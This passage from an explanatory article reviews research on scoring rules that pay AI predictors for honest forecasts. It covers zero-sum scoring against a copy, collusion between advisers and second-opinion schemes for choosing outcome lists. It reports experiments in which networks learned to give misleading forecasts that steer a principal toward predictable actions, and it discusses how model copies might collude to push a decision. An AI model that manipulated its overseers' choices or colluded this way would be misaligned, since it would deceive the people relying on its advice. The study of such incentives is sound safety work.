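Oesterheld was not convinced. To pay a share, the principal only has to rate the outcome that occurs, and she doesn't need to write down a utility function beforehand. Under zero-sum scoring she has to compare whole distributions of outcomes, which may be enormous. Oesterheld worried that this would encourage predictors to search for actions whose distributions look good to her, and thought people would judge a single outcome more reliably. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the predicted consequences than for a utility function to effectively determine the choice.

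One scheme relies on a rating after the fact, which the outcome itself can corrupt, as with the patient whom a drug leaves content with anything. The other relies on a judgement beforehand, which avoids this problem but can miss whatever the description leaves out. Zero-sum scoring has a clear advantage if the aim is to avoid creating a predictor that benefits when the principal's measured utility is high, as Oesterheld's first predictor does. Oesterheld's scheme has the advantage if the advisers have different information.

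### When the advisers know different things

Zero-sum scoring rewards accuracy without giving anyone shares. This is compatible with Theorem 6.1, which seems to forbid it, because Hudson assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Once A has reported honestly, B's evidence cannot imply different probabilities, so the information is not generic.

Suppose B believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5, but A knows nothing and gives every project an even chance. The company averages their forecasts. A's quadratic score is 0.5 whatever happens, so subtracting it from B's score doesn't change B's incentives. If B is honest, wind's average is higher, the company builds it, and B expects 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. If he claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and he expects about 0.06. B therefore still has the full original incentive to steer the company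 toward the more predictable project.

The optimistic rule prevents B from understating a project's prospects, but not from overstating them. With two advisers, B is paid as if he had traded in a market that opened at A's forecasts. If A is right about solar but far too pessimistic about wind, B can profit by overpricing wind, as a trader could in 2010.

An honest mistake can also determine what the company builds. Suppose solar has a 0.5 chance and wind 0.4, but A sincerely gives wind 0.9. The company builds wind, whatever B reports about it. On the squared-error scale, B expects to earn 0.25 from A's mistake if the company builds wind and nothing if it builds solar, where they agree, so he has no reason to help the company avoid the mistake.

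Theorem 6.1 implies that a different contest for accuracy can't solve this for generic information, because any procedure that always finds the best action and gives each adviser a strict incentive to reveal what he knows must pay in shares. Hudson lists different information as an open problem and suggests that it matters less when one model contains both predictors. Two copies of a network do have nearly the same information, but they also have the same blind spots, and neither can profit from correcting a shared error.

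Advisers could also collude. Their total pay is fixed, so they cannot get more from the principal by agreeing on a lie, and two advisers cannot exploit an honest third if all three know the same things. But two advisers who both want wind built for some outside reason can understate solar without reducing their total pay, as in the last row of the earlier table. Each could earn more by breaking the agreement, which discourages collusion. This may not deter two copies of the same model, because a copy that expects the other to act as it does will expect a payment of zero whether it is honest or lies.

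### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate network with random weights determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random utilities usually chose the action that looked best. Where the forecasts differed, she believed the more optimistic one. Training took into account how each forecast changed her choice, so it rewarded manipulation directly.

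Some models trained on the plain logarithmic score. Others trained on the zero-sum score against either an identical copy of themselves or a slightly different version made with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

Under the plain score, the models became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped improving when it fell. The models had learned to steer her toward predictable actions by giving misleading forecasts for the others. This problem reinforced itself, because once a forecast for an action was badly wrong, the model had more incentive to keep her from choosing that action. Under both zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept rising. The 2025 version reports that the differences from the plain score were statistically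 significant.

A short calculation shows why an identical copy removes the incentive. Let D(a) be the probability that the principal takes action a, s(a) the model's expected score on it, and s′(a) the copy's. A small change in the forecasts changes the model's expected pay by

Σ D(a) × change in s(a) + Σ [s(a) − s′(a)] × change in D(a)

The second sum is the reward for influencing her choice. It is zero when the copy makes the same forecasts, so only the ordinary reward for accuracy remains.

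The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as training that ignored the forecasts' influence, as the calculation predicts. The dropout version reduced it faster and further, and gave the principal higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over training that ignored influence, but not over training against an identical copy.

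The 2024 paper suggests that dropout helped because the principal tried a wider range of actions. The 2025 version suggests instead that when two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate predictor has an incentive to get that action chosen. The same incentive causes trouble when advisers know different things, but it appears to have been useful here, where the differences were small and random.

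The results held when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors. But these networks learned to manipulate because the training method computed the reward for doing so. The experiments do not show whether zero-sum scoring would restrain a capable model that had learned to manipulate in some other way, such as by searching through possible forecasts.

### Asking only about what matters

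Every scheme so far assumes that someone has already listed the possible outcomes. The principal may miss something important if the list is too short, and can't read the forecast if it is too long. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) ask whether the advisers can be paid to draw up the list.

In their example, a company must decide whether to replace its old software. It values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The probabilities, in that order, are 5, 65, 25 and 5 per cent for the old system and 45, 30, 5 and 20 per cent for the new one. If the list merges several outcomes, the company treats them as equally likely within the group, and it keeps the old system in a tie:

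| Outcomes listed | Old system | New system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Keep |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Keep |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | Replace |
| One group containing everything | 6.00 | 6.00 | Keep |

The company loses nothing by merging the two kinds of success. If it also merges the two kinds of failure, it makes the wrong decision, because it can no longer see that the new system's failures are mostly major. The last row leads to the right decision by luck. The company might want the shortest list that leads to the right decision, which here gives it no information, or the shortest list that leads to a decision no further detail could change, which has three groups.

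A single agent can't be given a strict incentive to provide either. In some decisions no detail matters, so the shortest adequate list has only one group. A payment that always elicits the shortest adequate list must therefore pay the most for a one-group list, and the agent can then provide that list every time. The company sees the result of only one action, so it can't tell that a detail about the other action would have changed its mind.

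Hudson and colleagues solve this with a second opinion. The first agent proposes a list, and the second may split its groups further. Each list has a simplicity score S between 0 and 1. The first agent receives

2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the second list changes the decision

and the second agent receives the negative of this. Suppose simplicity is 1 minus a quarter for each group. If the first agent lists only success and failure, the second splits failure in two, the decision changes, and the first agent receives 1 − 0.25 − 4 = −3.25. A single group does little better, at −3. With three groups the second agent can't change the decision, so it repeats the list and the first agent receives 0.25. Listing all four outcomes would earn zero. The three-group list is therefore the best choice.

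If the company only wants the right decision, it can let the first agent rebut the second. The second agent then gains by changing the decision only if the first cannot change it back with more detail. A further version adds zero-sum scoring so that the agents provide forecasts as well as the list. Like Hudson's earlier scheme, this version assumes that both agents have the same beliefs.

### Pixels and unit tests

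The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A model saw an image and chose which pixels to reveal to a judge, another network that had to name the digit. More pixels correspond to a more detailed list of outcomes. After 400 training steps, the model revealed an average of 34.9 of the image's 784 pixels, and the judge was right 98.6 per cent of the time. When the model had to use the same pixel positions for two images, the average was 54.3 pixels, with the same accuracy per digit.

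The theory also requires that no further pixels can change the judge's decision. Hudson and colleagues tested this by searching for up to 32 additional pixels that would change it, and the result was weaker. In the basic version, only 41 per cent of the selections for single images both withstood this search and matched the decision on the full image. Stricter training raised the figure to 91 per cent, but the model then revealed about 72 pixels. The judge could usually name the digit from the smaller selections, but an opponent could often have misled it by revealing carefully chosen extra pixels from the same image.

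The second experiment asked language models to write unit tests, short checks that a program gives the right output for a particular input. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, used the results to decide which of two programs was better. With a plain request, Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 tests on average. The most insistent requests for brevity reduced this to just under 2, but the judge then made more mistakes. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal game did better than the ordinary prompts on both brevity and accuracy. One of them led to 2.5 tests on average and correct decisions 86 per cent of the time. The game was only described to the model; no second agent replied and the model received no reward. The comparison shows that the description is a useful instruction, but it doesn't test the incentives.

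Hudson and colleagues then trained eight open models on the actual rewards, with a copy of each model as its judge. On problems held back from training, the results were as follows:

| Model | Tests before | Tests after | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
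| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Six of the eight models wrote fewer tests after training. Accuracy fell for seven of the eight, though only Nemotron 3 Nano's decline was statistically significant, and Hudson and colleagues describe accuracy as close to flat. Two of the three models that cut the most tests lost more than six percentage points. The trained models seem to have left out even some tests that would have changed the decision, although in the theory an agent never gains by doing so.
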